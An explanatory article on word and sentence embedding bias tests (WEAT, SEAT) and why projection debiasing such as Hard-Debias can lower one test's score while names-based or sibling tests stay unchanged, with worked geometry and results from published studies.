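# Why debiasing a text encoder on one bias test can leave other bias tests unchanged

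## How association tests score an encoder

An encoder is a model that turns a word or sentence into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Programs for web search, document classification and many other tasks use embeddings in place of the text. Encoders learn from large collections of human writing, and their embeddings pick up the associations in that writing, including stereotypes. For example, male names tend to lie closer to words about careers, and female names closer to words about family. Since 2016, researchers have measured such stereotypes with association tests, which compare how similar two groups of embeddings are to two other groups. They have also proposed "debiasing" methods that lower the scores. But a method that lowers the score on one test often leaves the score on a closely related test unchanged or raises it, partly because of how the score is calculated.

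### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Older encoders are tables with one fixed vector per word. The best known, GloVe, derives its vectors from how often words occur near each other. One widely used version was trained on 840 billion words of web text and has a vector of 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million words and word forms. Newer encoders, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, compute a word's vector from the sentence it appears in, so "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

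Both kinds place words with related meanings in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator divides out the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles, and −1 for two that point in opposite directions.

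What counts as a high cosine depends on the encoder. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, drew 2,000 embeddings at random from each of seven models and compared them pair by pair. The mean cosine was 0.19 in a GloVe table, 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2, where almost all vectors point in nearly the same direction. This crowding is called anisotropy. A cosine of 0.8 would indicate a close relation in GloVe but is about average for a random pair in BERT, so a single cosine is a poor measure of bias. Association tests use differences between cosines instead.

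### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It is modelled on the implicit association test from psychology, in which people sort words into categories using two keys. If people sort faster when female names share a key with family words than with career words, psychologists take the difference as a sign that people associate female names more strongly with family than with career. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors, instead of sorting speed, to measure association.

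The test uses four lists of words: two target sets, X and Y, and two attribute sets, A and B. In the test of gender and careers, X contains eight male names, such as John, Paul and Mike, and Y contains eight female names, such as Amy, Joan and Lisa. A contains eight career words, such as "executive", "salary" and "office", and B contains eight family words, such as "home", "parents" and "wedding".

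The calculation starts with one target word w and its association with the attributes:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The score for "John" is its average cosine with the career words minus its average cosine with the family words. A positive score means the name is closer, on average, to the career words than to the family words.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, rewrite this quantity in a form that makes its geometry plain. Scale every attribute vector to length 1, and let ā be the average of the vectors in A and b̄ the average of those in B. Then

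s(w, A, B) = cos(w, ā − b̄) · ‖ā − b̄‖

A WEAT therefore measures each target word along a single direction, from the average of the attribute words in B to the average of those in A. Another test of the same stereotype with different attribute words measures along another direction, and the definition does not guarantee that the two directions are close.

Adding up the associations gives the test statistic:

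S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The number that most papers report is the effect size d. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, define it, as Caliskan and her co-authors had, with a standard deviation taken over the words of both target sets together:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y

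A d of 0 means no measured association. A positive value means the sets pair up as the stereotype predicts (male names with careers, female names with family), and a negative value means the reverse pairing. Debiasing researchers count both positive and negative values as bias, and often average the absolute values of d over several tests.

On GloVe, Caliskan and colleagues obtained an effect size (d) of 1.81 for names and careers, 1.06 for mathematics against the arts (with gender words such as "man" and "she"), and 1.24 for science against the arts. The corresponding experiments on people had given effect sizes of 0.72, 0.82 and 1.47. Caliskan and her co-authors point out that the two sets of effect sizes are not comparable, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words and the subjects of the psychological test are people.

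Papers don't all give the same denominator for d. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) gives a formula that divides by the standard deviation of s(t, X, Y) over the words t in A and B, which swaps the roles of targets and attributes. The numerator stays the same because it is the dot product of two difference vectors, (x̄ − ȳ) · (ā − b̄), and their order doesn't matter. But the attribute words' scores generally have a different spread from the target words' scores, so the two formulas can give different values of d for the same cosines. The calculations below use the definition in May and colleagues.

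### The permutation test

WEAT also uses a permutation test, because an effect size alone does not show whether chance could have produced it. The test pools the target words, splits the pool in half in every possible way, and recomputes the test statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as the real split's. If male and female names did not differ in their association with careers, many splits would meet that threshold, and p would be large.

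Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits, which a computer can check one by one. Larger sets allow too many to check this way. Caliskan and her co-authors drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal distribution to the results and calculated the p-value from its tail. May and colleagues found that their data did not always follow a normal distribution, so they count the splits whose result exceeds the real value. When there are more than 100,000 possible splits, they sample 99,999 and add one that they treat as exceeding the real value, which makes 0.00001 the smallest p-value they can report.

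A large effect size does not guarantee a high degree of statistical significance, as Kurita, Vyas and colleagues remark in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019). Suppose each target set held only two words, with associations of 0.10 and 0.06 in one and −0.02 and −0.06 in the other. There are six ways to split the four words between the two sets. The real split has the largest statistic of the six, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17, the lowest value possible with sets this small. Yet the effect size is close to its maximum, as the next calculation shows.

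### Why shrinking every association leaves the score alone

The mean association is 0.08 in the first set and −0.04 in the second, a gap of 0.12. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.063, gives an effect size d of about 1.90. If all four associations are divided by ten, the gap falls to 0.012 and the standard deviation to 0.0063, so d is unchanged. The p-value also stays the same, because the test statistics of all six splits shrink by the same factor and keep their order.

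| Case | Associations in X | Associations in Y | Gap between means | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.02, −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.063 | 1.90 |
| All divided by ten | 0.010, 0.006 | −0.002, −0.006 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 1.90 |
| All nearer zero, sets more uniform | 0.03, 0.03 | −0.01, −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 2.00 |
| Sets matched | 0.04, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.00 |

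These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by the number of words, n. May and colleagues divide by n − 1 instead, as Caliskan and her co-authors do in their code. This changes 1.90 to 1.64. With either divisor, the result doesn't depend on scale.

A debiasing method can therefore remove nine tenths of every association in a test without changing the score. In the third row, every association has moved towards zero and the gap has fallen by two thirds, but d has gone up because the words within each set now all have the same association. In the fourth row, the score is a perfect 0 although one word in each set still has an association of 0.04 with attribute A. Schröder and colleagues prove in general that, with the population standard deviation, d always lies between −2 and 2, and that it reaches those limits when all the words within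 a set have the same association and the two sets differ. They also prove that d can be 0 while individual words remain biased.

Adding a constant to every word's association score does not change d either. For example, d would stay the same even if every mathematics word and every arts word moved 0.05 closer to the male terms.

Debiasing aims to give all target words the same association, but then the standard deviation is 0 and d is undefined. When the associations are tiny and nearly equal, the small differences that remain determine d, which can still be large even if those differences are noise.

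The score also changes little near its upper limit, even when the gap changes a lot. Ono and colleagues relate WEAT's d to Cohen's d, a standard measure in psychology for which 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally mark small, medium and large effects. Cohen's d divides the gap by the typical spread within each group and has no upper limit. WEAT divides the gap by the spread of both groups together, which includes the gap itself. In the first row of the table, the gap is six times the spread within each group. Halving the gap without changing that spread would lower WEAT's d only from 1.90 to 1.66.

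The length ‖ā − b̄‖ differs from one encoder to the next and multiplies every association in a test, so raw associations from GloVe and BERT are not on a common scale. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor and gives d the same range in every encoder. But d then measures how consistently the two target sets differ, relative to their spread, and not how strong the associations are.

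Schröder and her co-authors also found the problem in a working model. They tested job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with two selections of stereotypically male and female occupations. The male and female titles separated more clearly in the smaller selection, which most people would call the more obvious bias, but the effect size, d, was lower than in the larger one. Large differences in d were still informative. In an early GPT model, where male and female titles had similar associations, d was low. They conclude that WEAT can confirm a bias but is unsuited to measuring how much there is, which is what before-and-after comparisons of debiased encoders use it for.

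### From words to sentences

WEAT assumes one vector per word, but BERT and its successors were built for sentences. May and her co-authors therefore extended WEAT to the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT puts each word from a WEAT list into several short templates that add as little meaning as possible, then applies the WEAT formulas to the embeddings of the resulting sentences.

The number of templates depends on the kind of word. A name goes into eight templates, so eight names become 64 sentences. For Adam, these include "This is Adam.", "Adam is there." and "The person's name is Adam." A countable noun such as "caress" goes into fourteen templates, singular and plural, and an adjective such as "loud" goes into three.

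Many encoders return one vector for each piece of a sentence, so the tester must also choose how to get a single vector for the whole sentence. For BERT, May et al. used the vector of a special marker that stands for the sentence, while Meade et al. averaged the vectors of all the pieces in the model's last layer. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different embeddings, so BERT's scores may differ between papers even before any debiasing.

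The extra sentences affect the p-value more than the effect size. For an encoder that averages GloVe vectors, the names-and-careers test gave an effect size d of 1.81 on single words and 1.74 on sentences. The sentence-level result was significant at the 0.01 level even after a correction for the large number of tests in the study, while the word-level result was significant only without the correction. A permutation test gains power with every item, and SEAT counts the eight sentences about Adam as eight items although they differ only in their filler words.

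May and colleagues warn that a significant SEAT score is evidence of bias, but a score near zero is not evidence that an encoder is unbiased. They also found that closely related tests gave conflicting results on several encoders.

### The numbered tests

Papers on debiasing refer to these tests by their row numbers in the original WEAT paper. May and her co-authors made alternate versions of several tests, marked with a "b", by replacing given names with group terms such as "man" and "she", or the other way round. This produced six tests of gender bias. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) use all six in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, as do Meade and his co-authors in their work.

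| Test | How the test represents men and women | Topics it contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Names | Career / family |
| 6b | Terms | Career / family |
| 7 | Terms | Mathematics / arts |
| 7b | Names | Mathematics / arts |
| 8 | Terms | Science / arts |
| 8b | Names | Science / arts |

The letter "b" marks the version that replaces names with terms in Test 6, and terms with names in Tests 7 and 8. Test 6 uses names as targets and topics as attributes, so it measures names along a career–family direction, whereas Tests 7 and 8 use topics as targets and measure them along a male–female direction.

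Some of these related tests are very similar. In the original word lists, Tests 7 and 8 share seven of their eight arts words, differing only in that one has "sculpture" and the other has "Shakespeare". They also share five of the eight male terms and five of the eight female terms. Only the mathematics and science lists have no word in common. If d measured an encoder's general tendency to link men with technical subjects and women with the arts, the two scores should move together when someone debiases the encoder.

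For race, Meade and colleagues use Tests 3, 4 and 5, which compare how European American and African American names associate with pleasant and unpleasant words. They also use Tests 3b and 5b, which use group terms instead of names, and two tests of the "angry black woman" stereotype, ABW-1 and ABW-2. Their four religion tests compare how Christian terms and either Muslim terms (Religion-1 and Religion-2) or Jewish terms (Religion-1b and Religion-2b) associate with favourable and unfavourable words.

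Projection debiasing leaves the encoder unchanged. It uses group words such as "he" and "she" to estimate a bias subspace, the direction or directions that carry group information, and subtracts the part of each embedding that lies in that subspace. The other family of methods changes the encoder by training it further, either on altered data, such as text with "he" and "she" swapped, or with altered settings, such as a higher rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

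## Word embeddings debiased with gender words and retested with names

The best-known projection method predates BERT and works on tables of word vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used word pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction, then removed it from the vectors of words that should be neutral. Other researchers later retested the debiased vectors with given names instead of gender words and found the stereotypes again.

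### Hard-Debias

Bolukbasi and colleagues used word2vec vectors learned from Google News articles. They scaled each 300-number vector to length 1. Their method, which later papers call Hard-Debias, has three steps.

The first step estimates the gender direction from ten word pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. Mary–John is the only pair of names. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's in each pair gives ten difference vectors. These point in different directions, whereas they would be parallel if gender were a single clean direction. They differ partly because words have other senses ("man" can mean humankind) and partly because word counts in any sample of text are noisy. The method therefore takes the first principal component of the ten differences, written g, which is the single direction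 that accounts for the most variation among them.

A principal component can miss what the pairs have in common because it squares each component, which removes the sign. For example, if two pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), they agree on the first axis and cancel on the second, yet the first principal component is the second axis. Schröder and colleagues used a similar example in a proof and found a similar problem in BERT, where two unusual pairs out of 25 largely determined the result.

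The second step, "neutralize", removes g from every word that is not gendered by definition:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The numerator subtracts the word vector's component along g, and the denominator rescales the result to length 1. To decide which words to leave unchanged, Bolukbasi and his co-authors used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the three million words in the vocabulary.

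The third step, "equalize", deals with gendered pairs such as grandmother and grandfather. It keeps their difference in gender and erases every other difference between them. Let ν be the average of the two vectors with its component along g removed. The two words then become

e′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

with a plus sign for one and a minus sign for the other. The two new vectors differ only along g, and a neutralized word has no component along g, so it has exactly the same cosine with both. After this step "babysit" is as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

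This guarantee holds exactly for every neutralized word and every pair on the equalize list. So if all the gender words in a terms test come from equalized pairs, every mathematics word and every arts word must have an association of 0.

Bolukbasi and his co-authors checked the debiased embeddings with analogies. They used a program to generate 150 word pairs that relate to each other as "she" does to "he", and asked crowd-workers which ones reflected stereotypes. Debiasing reduced the share of stereotypical pairs from 19% to 6%. It also changed the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to …" from "nurse" to "physician".

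They also described a subtler problem called indirect bias. In the original vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of the three words is gendered by definition. To measure how much of a similarity is due to gender, they removed g from both word vectors, rescaled them, and calculated the share of the similarity that disappeared. For "receptionist" and "softball" the share was 67%. Hard-Debias moved "receptionist" down the list of words at the softball end. But without ground truth on indirect bias, it was hard to quantify how well the method reduced it, and they reported only promising examples.

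### GN-GloVe

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, trained new vectors instead of correcting old ones. Their GN-GloVe reserves the last number in each vector for gender and tries to keep gender out of the rest. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

J_G is GloVe's usual objective. J_D pushes apart the last coordinates of words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition. J_E penalizes neutral words if their other coordinates have any component along a gender direction, which the program estimates from listed word pairs. A user can then drop the last coordinate.

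Zhao and colleagues measured how far occupation words lie along the line between "he" and "she". The average was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe after Hard-Debias. Like the analogy check in 2016, this measure relies on the same kind of gender words as the debiasing.

### The names tests

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, ran three WEAT tests on the published vectors from both projects. The career/family test (Test 6) already used names. The mathematics/arts and science/arts tests normally use gender words, which the two methods handle well by design, so Gonen and Goldberg put in the names from the career/family test. This turned Tests 7 and 8 into Tests 7b and 8b. The p-values after debiasing were:

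| Test, with names | Hard-Debias | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Career / family | 0 | 0.000077 |
| Mathematics / arts | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| Science / arts | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

The words can be split in 12,870 ways, so a p-value of 0.00016 corresponds to two splits and 0.00031 to four. In those tests, almost no other split separates the words as well as the real one. The science/arts result for Hard-Debias is much weaker. It passes the usual threshold of 0.05 but would fail a standard correction for running three tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.017.

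These values show that associations between names and stereotyped topics survived both methods. Gonen and Goldberg give no effect sizes and no p-values for the original vectors, so it's unclear how much the methods reduced these associations.

Gonen and Goldberg's other experiments compare the vectors before and after debiasing. In one, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias with 92.5% accuracy after Hard-Debias, compared with 99.9% before. Accuracy was 85.6% for GN-GloVe, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe trained on the same text. Random sorting would give about 50%.

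They also trained a classifier on the vectors of 1,000 strongly biased words to predict each word's original bias, then tested it on 4,000 other words. Its accuracy fell from 98.25% on the original vectors to 88.88% after Hard-Debias, and from 98.65% to 96.53% for GN-GloVe.

Gonen and Goldberg's explanation is that debiasing changes a word's distance to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its distance to most other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". To measure this, they counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had a male bias in the original vectors. The count correlated with the profession's original bias at 0.747 before Hard-Debias and 0.606 after.

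Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, dispute what the clusters mean. "Nurse" and "receptionist" may cluster because the jobs are similar, and a classifier could then recover the stereotype from job types that happen to line up with gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "footballer" and "football", which are close for reasons other than gender. This is a strong objection to the clustering and classifier results, which could arise even if nothing in the debiased vectors referred to men or women. It applies less well to the names tests, because "Amy" and "John" refer to women and men, and an association between male names and careers is the stereotype itself.

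### Why removing one direction can miss the names

A three-dimensional example is enough to reproduce the pattern. The first axis represents the gender of words like "he" and "she", the second represents the gender of names, and the third represents everything the words share. All vectors have length 1.

| Word | Original vector | After removing the first axis and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Male / female term | (±0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |
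| Male / female name | (0, ±0.6, 0.8) | (0, ±0.6, 0.8) |
| Career word | (0.3, 0.3, 0.906) | (0, 0.314, 0.949) |
| Family word | (−0.3, −0.3, 0.906) | (0, −0.314, 0.949) |

Before debiasing, the male term has a cosine of about 0.90 with the career word and 0.54 with the family word, so its association is 0.36. The female term's association is −0.36, so the two associations differ by 0.72. The test with names gives the same numbers because the career and family words each have equal components along both axes.

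Removing the first axis from every vector makes the male and female terms identical, so the gap in the terms test falls to 0. The names had no component along that axis, so they don't change. The career and family words become shorter, and rescaling them to length 1 enlarges their remaining components, including the one along the second axis. The gap in the names test therefore rises from 0.72 to about 0.75.

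The example uses raw gaps because the effect size, d, would be useless here. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, show that when each set contains only one word, d is always 2 or −2, its limits. For the names test, d would be 2 both before and after debiasing.

The rule behind the example follows from the form of the gap given earlier, (x̄ − ȳ) · (ā − b̄), the product of the difference between the two target sets and the difference between the two attribute sets. Removing a direction g from all the vectors changes it, before any rescaling, to

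new gap = old gap − [(x̄ − ȳ) · g] × [(ā − b̄) · g]

Projection changes a test's gap only if both differences between that test's own words have components in the removed subspace. The amount removed is the product of the two components. In the terms test this is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is the whole gap, and in the names test it is 0 × 0.6 = 0. If the components have opposite signs, the product is negative and debiasing increases the gap.

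*Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, a documentation page for the software toolkit Responsibly, derives the same product of two directions and compares it with the direct bias that Bolukbasi and his co-authors measured. Direct bias involves only one direction, g, so removing g from the neutral words always reduces their direct bias to zero. A WEAT score also depends on a second direction, which the debiasing method does not use.

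Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection makes GloVe or word2vec vectors equivalent to vectors trained on unbiased text, but only with respect to the word pairs that define the subspace. Removing the direction from "man" to "woman" does not guarantee the same result for "policeman" and "policewoman", whose difference may point in another direction. Even for the defining pairs, the guarantee requires removing every direction that the pair differences span, whereas Hard-Debias removes only their first principal component. The guarantee also requires that the vectors not be rescaled to length 1 before projection, but Hard-Debias starts by rescaling them.

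### How much names and gender words overlap

The three-dimensional example places names and gender words at right angles to isolate the mechanism, but in real embeddings they partly share directions. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) used GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia to compute one gender direction from gendered word pairs and another from ten common male and ten common female names. The dot product of the two directions was 0.809, which corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees.

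Tilting the names in the example to that angle makes the outcome less extreme. The names test then starts with a gap of 1.01, and removing the first axis lowers it to 0.51. The terms test still falls to 0. On this estimate, debiasing with gender words should remove much, but not all, of the association with names.

Dev and Phillips tested both directions with their own embedding coherence test. It ranks a list of professions by their similarity to the average male vector, ranks them again by their similarity to the average female vector, and correlates the two rankings. A score of 1 means the order is the same for both genders. They ran one version with gender words and one with names.

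| Treatment | Score with gender words | Score with names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| Projection, gender-word direction | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| Projection, names direction | 0.943 | 0.999 |
| Random swaps of gender words in the training text | 0.983 | 0.714 |

The two scores closest to 1 are not very informative, since each comes from removing the same difference that the test then measures. The scores of 0.935 and 0.943 are more informative. Both are well above the untreated scores, so each projection also reduced the bias measured with the other kind of word, but did not remove it. For the last row, Dev and Phillips swapped words such as "he" and "she", but not names, with a probability of one half throughout Wikipedia and trained new vectors on the result. The score with gender words rose almost to 1, while the score with names fell below the untreated score.

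In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) report the effect sizes that the 2019 names tests lacked. They trained word2vec vectors on Wikipedia and the news archive Gigaword, then applied their own version of Hard-Debias, which removes two directions instead of one. In a second version, they added 5,000 given names in male–female pairs to the equalize list.

| Vectors | Mathematics / arts (terms) | Science / arts (terms) | Career / family (names) |
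|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword, original | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| Gigaword, Hard-Debias | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Gigaword, Hard-Debias with names | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia, original | 1.64 | 1.51 | 1.88 |
| Wikipedia, Hard-Debias | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.67 |
| Wikipedia, Hard-Debias with names | −0.46 | −0.42 | 0.85 |

The Gigaword results fit the geometric explanation well. After ordinary Hard-Debias, neither terms test was still statistically significant, while the score on the names test fell by about a third and stayed significant. When the names were added to the list, the names test was no longer significant either (p = 0.15).

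In the Wikipedia embeddings, ordinary Hard-Debias left all three tests significant, including the two with gender words. The associations may have shrunk much more than the scores, because the effect size does not depend on scale, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues report only the effect size (d) and p-value. Their results show that Hard-Debias does not always make tests with gender words non-significant while leaving tests with names significant.

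Adding names also trains the vectors on words used in the test, since a list of the 2,500 most frequent American names for each gender very likely includes John, Paul, Amy and Lisa. The added names did little to break up the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found. On a measure of how cleanly the most biased words separate by gender, the version with names scored only 11% below the original vectors on Gigaword and 1% below them on Wikipedia. A user who ran only the names test would have seen a large improvement.

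Dev and Phillips avoided the problem of shared names in a separate experiment on race. They estimated a direction from half of a set of European American and African American names, removed it, and ran a WEAT on the other half with pleasant and unpleasant words. The effect size fell from 1.803 to 0.425, averaged over three ways of choosing the halves. The test names had not been used to estimate the direction, but they were of the same kind and evidently had large components along it. For names typical of older and younger generations, the same procedure lowered the effect size only from 0.915 to 0.704.

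### Different measures, different winners

Changing the bias measure can affect the results as much as changing the test words. *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding* (Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore, 2023) applied Hard-Debias and a milder variant, soft debiasing, to word2vec, GloVe and FastText vectors. Both methods come from the 2016 paper. Soft debiasing reduces the gender component of neutral words while trying to preserve the similarities between all words.

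They scored each version on four measures. WEAT, here with gender words, and the coherence test are familiar by now. A third measure, relative negative sentiment bias, trains a classifier to separate positive from negative words and then calculates how unevenly it assigns negative sentiment to words for different groups, with 0 as the ideal. The fourth uses analogies. Each item offers four word pairs, and the program picks the one that best matches "he" and "she". One pair is gendered by definition (gentleman–lady), one is a stereotype (doctor–nurse) and two have nothing to do with gender (dog–cat). These are the results for word2vec:

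| Measure | Original | Soft | Hard | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career / family | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.03 | Hard |
| Coherence, career words | 0.714 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Soft and hard |
| Sentiment bias, career / family | 0.0059 | 0.0057 | 0.0065 | Soft |
| Analogies, stereotyped pair chosen | 13.4% | 10.2% | 11.6% | Soft |
| Analogies, definitional pair chosen | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.5% | Original |

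Hard-Debias brought the WEAT score almost to 0 but made the sentiment score slightly worse than in the untreated vectors. The same happened in FastText, where WEAT fell from 0.38 to 0.03 and the sentiment score rose from 0.0026 to 0.0031. In GloVe, both scores improved. The differences in the sentiment score are small and have no error margins, so they are better evidence that debiasing didn't improve that score than that it worsened it.

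The drop in definitional pairs seems more likely to reflect a loss of legitimate information about gender than the remaining bias that Fersini and colleagues see in it. The share of stereotyped choices fell too, and only the share of unrelated pairs such as dog–cat grew, from 3.9% to 8.9% in word2vec. Zhao and colleagues, who built the analogy items, had seen the same thing in GloVe in 2018. Hard-Debias cut the correct choices from 57.5% to 25% on 40 items with definitional pairs that they had kept out of GN-GloVe's training lists.

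Even within WEAT, the improvement was uneven. In word2vec, Hard-Debias reduced the score on the science/arts test from 0.90 to 0.00, but a test with words for traditional men's and women's roles still scored 0.74, down from 1.83.

### Debiasing that carried over

Given the same geometry, debiasing should transfer when it removes directions that many stereotypes share. Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) chose their directions for this reason in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*. The stereotype content model is a psychological theory that people judge social groups mainly on warmth and competence, and see disfavoured groups as cold, incompetent or both.

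The researchers worked with BERT, so they could not simply edit a table of vectors. Instead, they trained the encoder further on sentences from Reddit, using a two-part loss. The first part penalizes any inner product between the embedding of a name and the average embeddings of words for warmth, coldness, competence and incompetence, which pushes the name towards a right angle with those averages. The names were typical of African Americans, European Americans and Mexican American women. The second part penalizes changes from the original embeddings, to preserve the linguistic information already in the encoder.

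To test the result, they used a version of WEAT that embeds each word in many different Reddit sentences and pools the effect sizes. They did not use any of the test's names in the debiasing. They also tested associations that the training had not targeted, with pleasant and unpleasant words and with stereotypes specific to Mexican American women and white men, such as "feisty".

| Groups and words compared | Targeted in training | Before | After |
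|---|---|---|---|
| European / African American, warmth | Yes | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| European / African American, competence | Yes | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| European / African American, pleasantness | No | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| European / African American, specific stereotypes | No | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| White men / Mexican American women, warmth | Yes | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| White men / Mexican American women, competence | Yes | 0.51 | −0.04 |
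| White men / Mexican American women, pleasantness | No | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| White men / Mexican American women, specific stereotypes | No | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Three of the four untargeted associations fell by about two thirds or more when tested with names that were not used in the debiasing. Ungless and colleagues suggest that pleasantness fell because warm words are also pleasant. This fits the rule for projection, since the pleasantness words have large components along the warmth direction. A general loss of language ability does not explain the drops, because the encoder's scores on a standard set of language tasks improved or stayed within two or three points of the original.

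The transfer was still incomplete. All four untargeted associations remained statistically significant, although small, and the association of white men with pleasantness barely changed. The experiment also covered only one encoder. SentenceDebias and INLP, which apply projection to sentence encoders, target gender, race or religion directly and have had more mixed results. Ungless and her co-authors note that both the training and test sentences came from Reddit, so they do not know how well the reduction would hold on other kinds of text.

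## Sibling tests disagree on encoders that nobody has debiased

When two related tests give different scores after debiasing, they may have differed before it too. May and colleagues, who introduced SEAT in 2019, found large differences between related tests in encoders that nobody had tried to debias. A programming error produced some of their results, but later work with other encoders and sentences also found that related tests disagreed.

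### Mathematics, science and engineers

May and her co-authors tested seven encoders. The simplest, CBoW, averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. InferSent, GenSen and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder are networks designed to produce one vector per sentence. The other three, ELMo, GPT and BERT, are language models, which learn by predicting words in text.

The mathematics/arts and science/arts tests (Tests 7 and 8) share most of their words and have sets of the same size, so an encoder should give them similar p-values. CBoW did, with 0.016 and 0.01 on single words and the lowest possible value, 0.00001, on both sentence versions. Three other encoders did not:

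| Encoder (sentence versions) | Mathematics / arts | Science / arts |
|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| BERT | 0.00001 | 0.14 |
| GenSen | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| GPT | 0.89 | 0.0001 |

BERT had a clear association for mathematics and no significant one for science. GenSen and GPT showed the opposite pattern, so neither test is simply more sensitive than the other. GPT's p-value of 0.89 on the mathematics test means that its score there was negative. Every split of the words has a counterpart that swaps the two halves and reverses the sign of the statistic, so only a score below 0 can give a p-value above 0.5. GPT therefore associated mathematics slightly more with women than with men, relative to the arts, but science clearly with men.

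Tests with so few words will always disagree somewhat. If words were assigned to the two target sets at random, the effect size d would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of items per set. This is 0.5 for eight words, so two tests of that size can easily differ by half a point because of the choice of words. For 64 sentences the formula gives 0.18, but that is too low for SEAT, where the 64 sentences contain only eight different names.

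May and colleagues also varied the sentences around the words. They based these tests on the double bind, a finding from psychology about women in jobs that people think of as male. People judge these women less likable than men in the same job if the women clearly succeed, and less competent if their success is uncertain. The tests compare eight male and eight female names in three versions: on their own, in SEAT's neutral templates, and in sentences such as "Amy is an engineer." In the third version, the attributes are also sentences, such as "The engineer is competent." A positive score favours men.

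| Trait and encoder | Words alone | Neutral templates | Sentences about engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, BERT | −0.81 | 0.39 | 1.17 |
| Competent, Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Likable, BERT | −0.55 | −0.35 | 0.99 |
| Likable, GPT | 0.91 | −0.20 | −0.87 |

BERT associates competence with women when given names alone, but with men when given sentences about engineers. Part of the change between the last two columns may be real, because the double bind concerns women in such jobs, not women in general. That does not explain the change from words to neutral templates, which should add almost no meaning. But the scores are imprecise. Only 1.51 and 1.17 were significant at the 0.01 level, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

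### An error in the code for ELMo

One strange result in the 2019 paper came from Tests 3, 4 and 5, the race tests that use names and pleasant or unpleasant words. Test 3 has 32 names per group and 25 words of each kind. Test 4 has only 16 names per group, and Test 5 also has only 8 words of each kind. Larger sets give a test more power, so the p-values should rise as the sets shrink from Test 3 to Test 5. They rose for CBoW, from 0.00001 on Tests 3 and 4 to 0.01 on Test 5, but fell for ELMo, from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001. May and colleagues inferred that ELMo produces substantially different embeddings for words with similar meanings.

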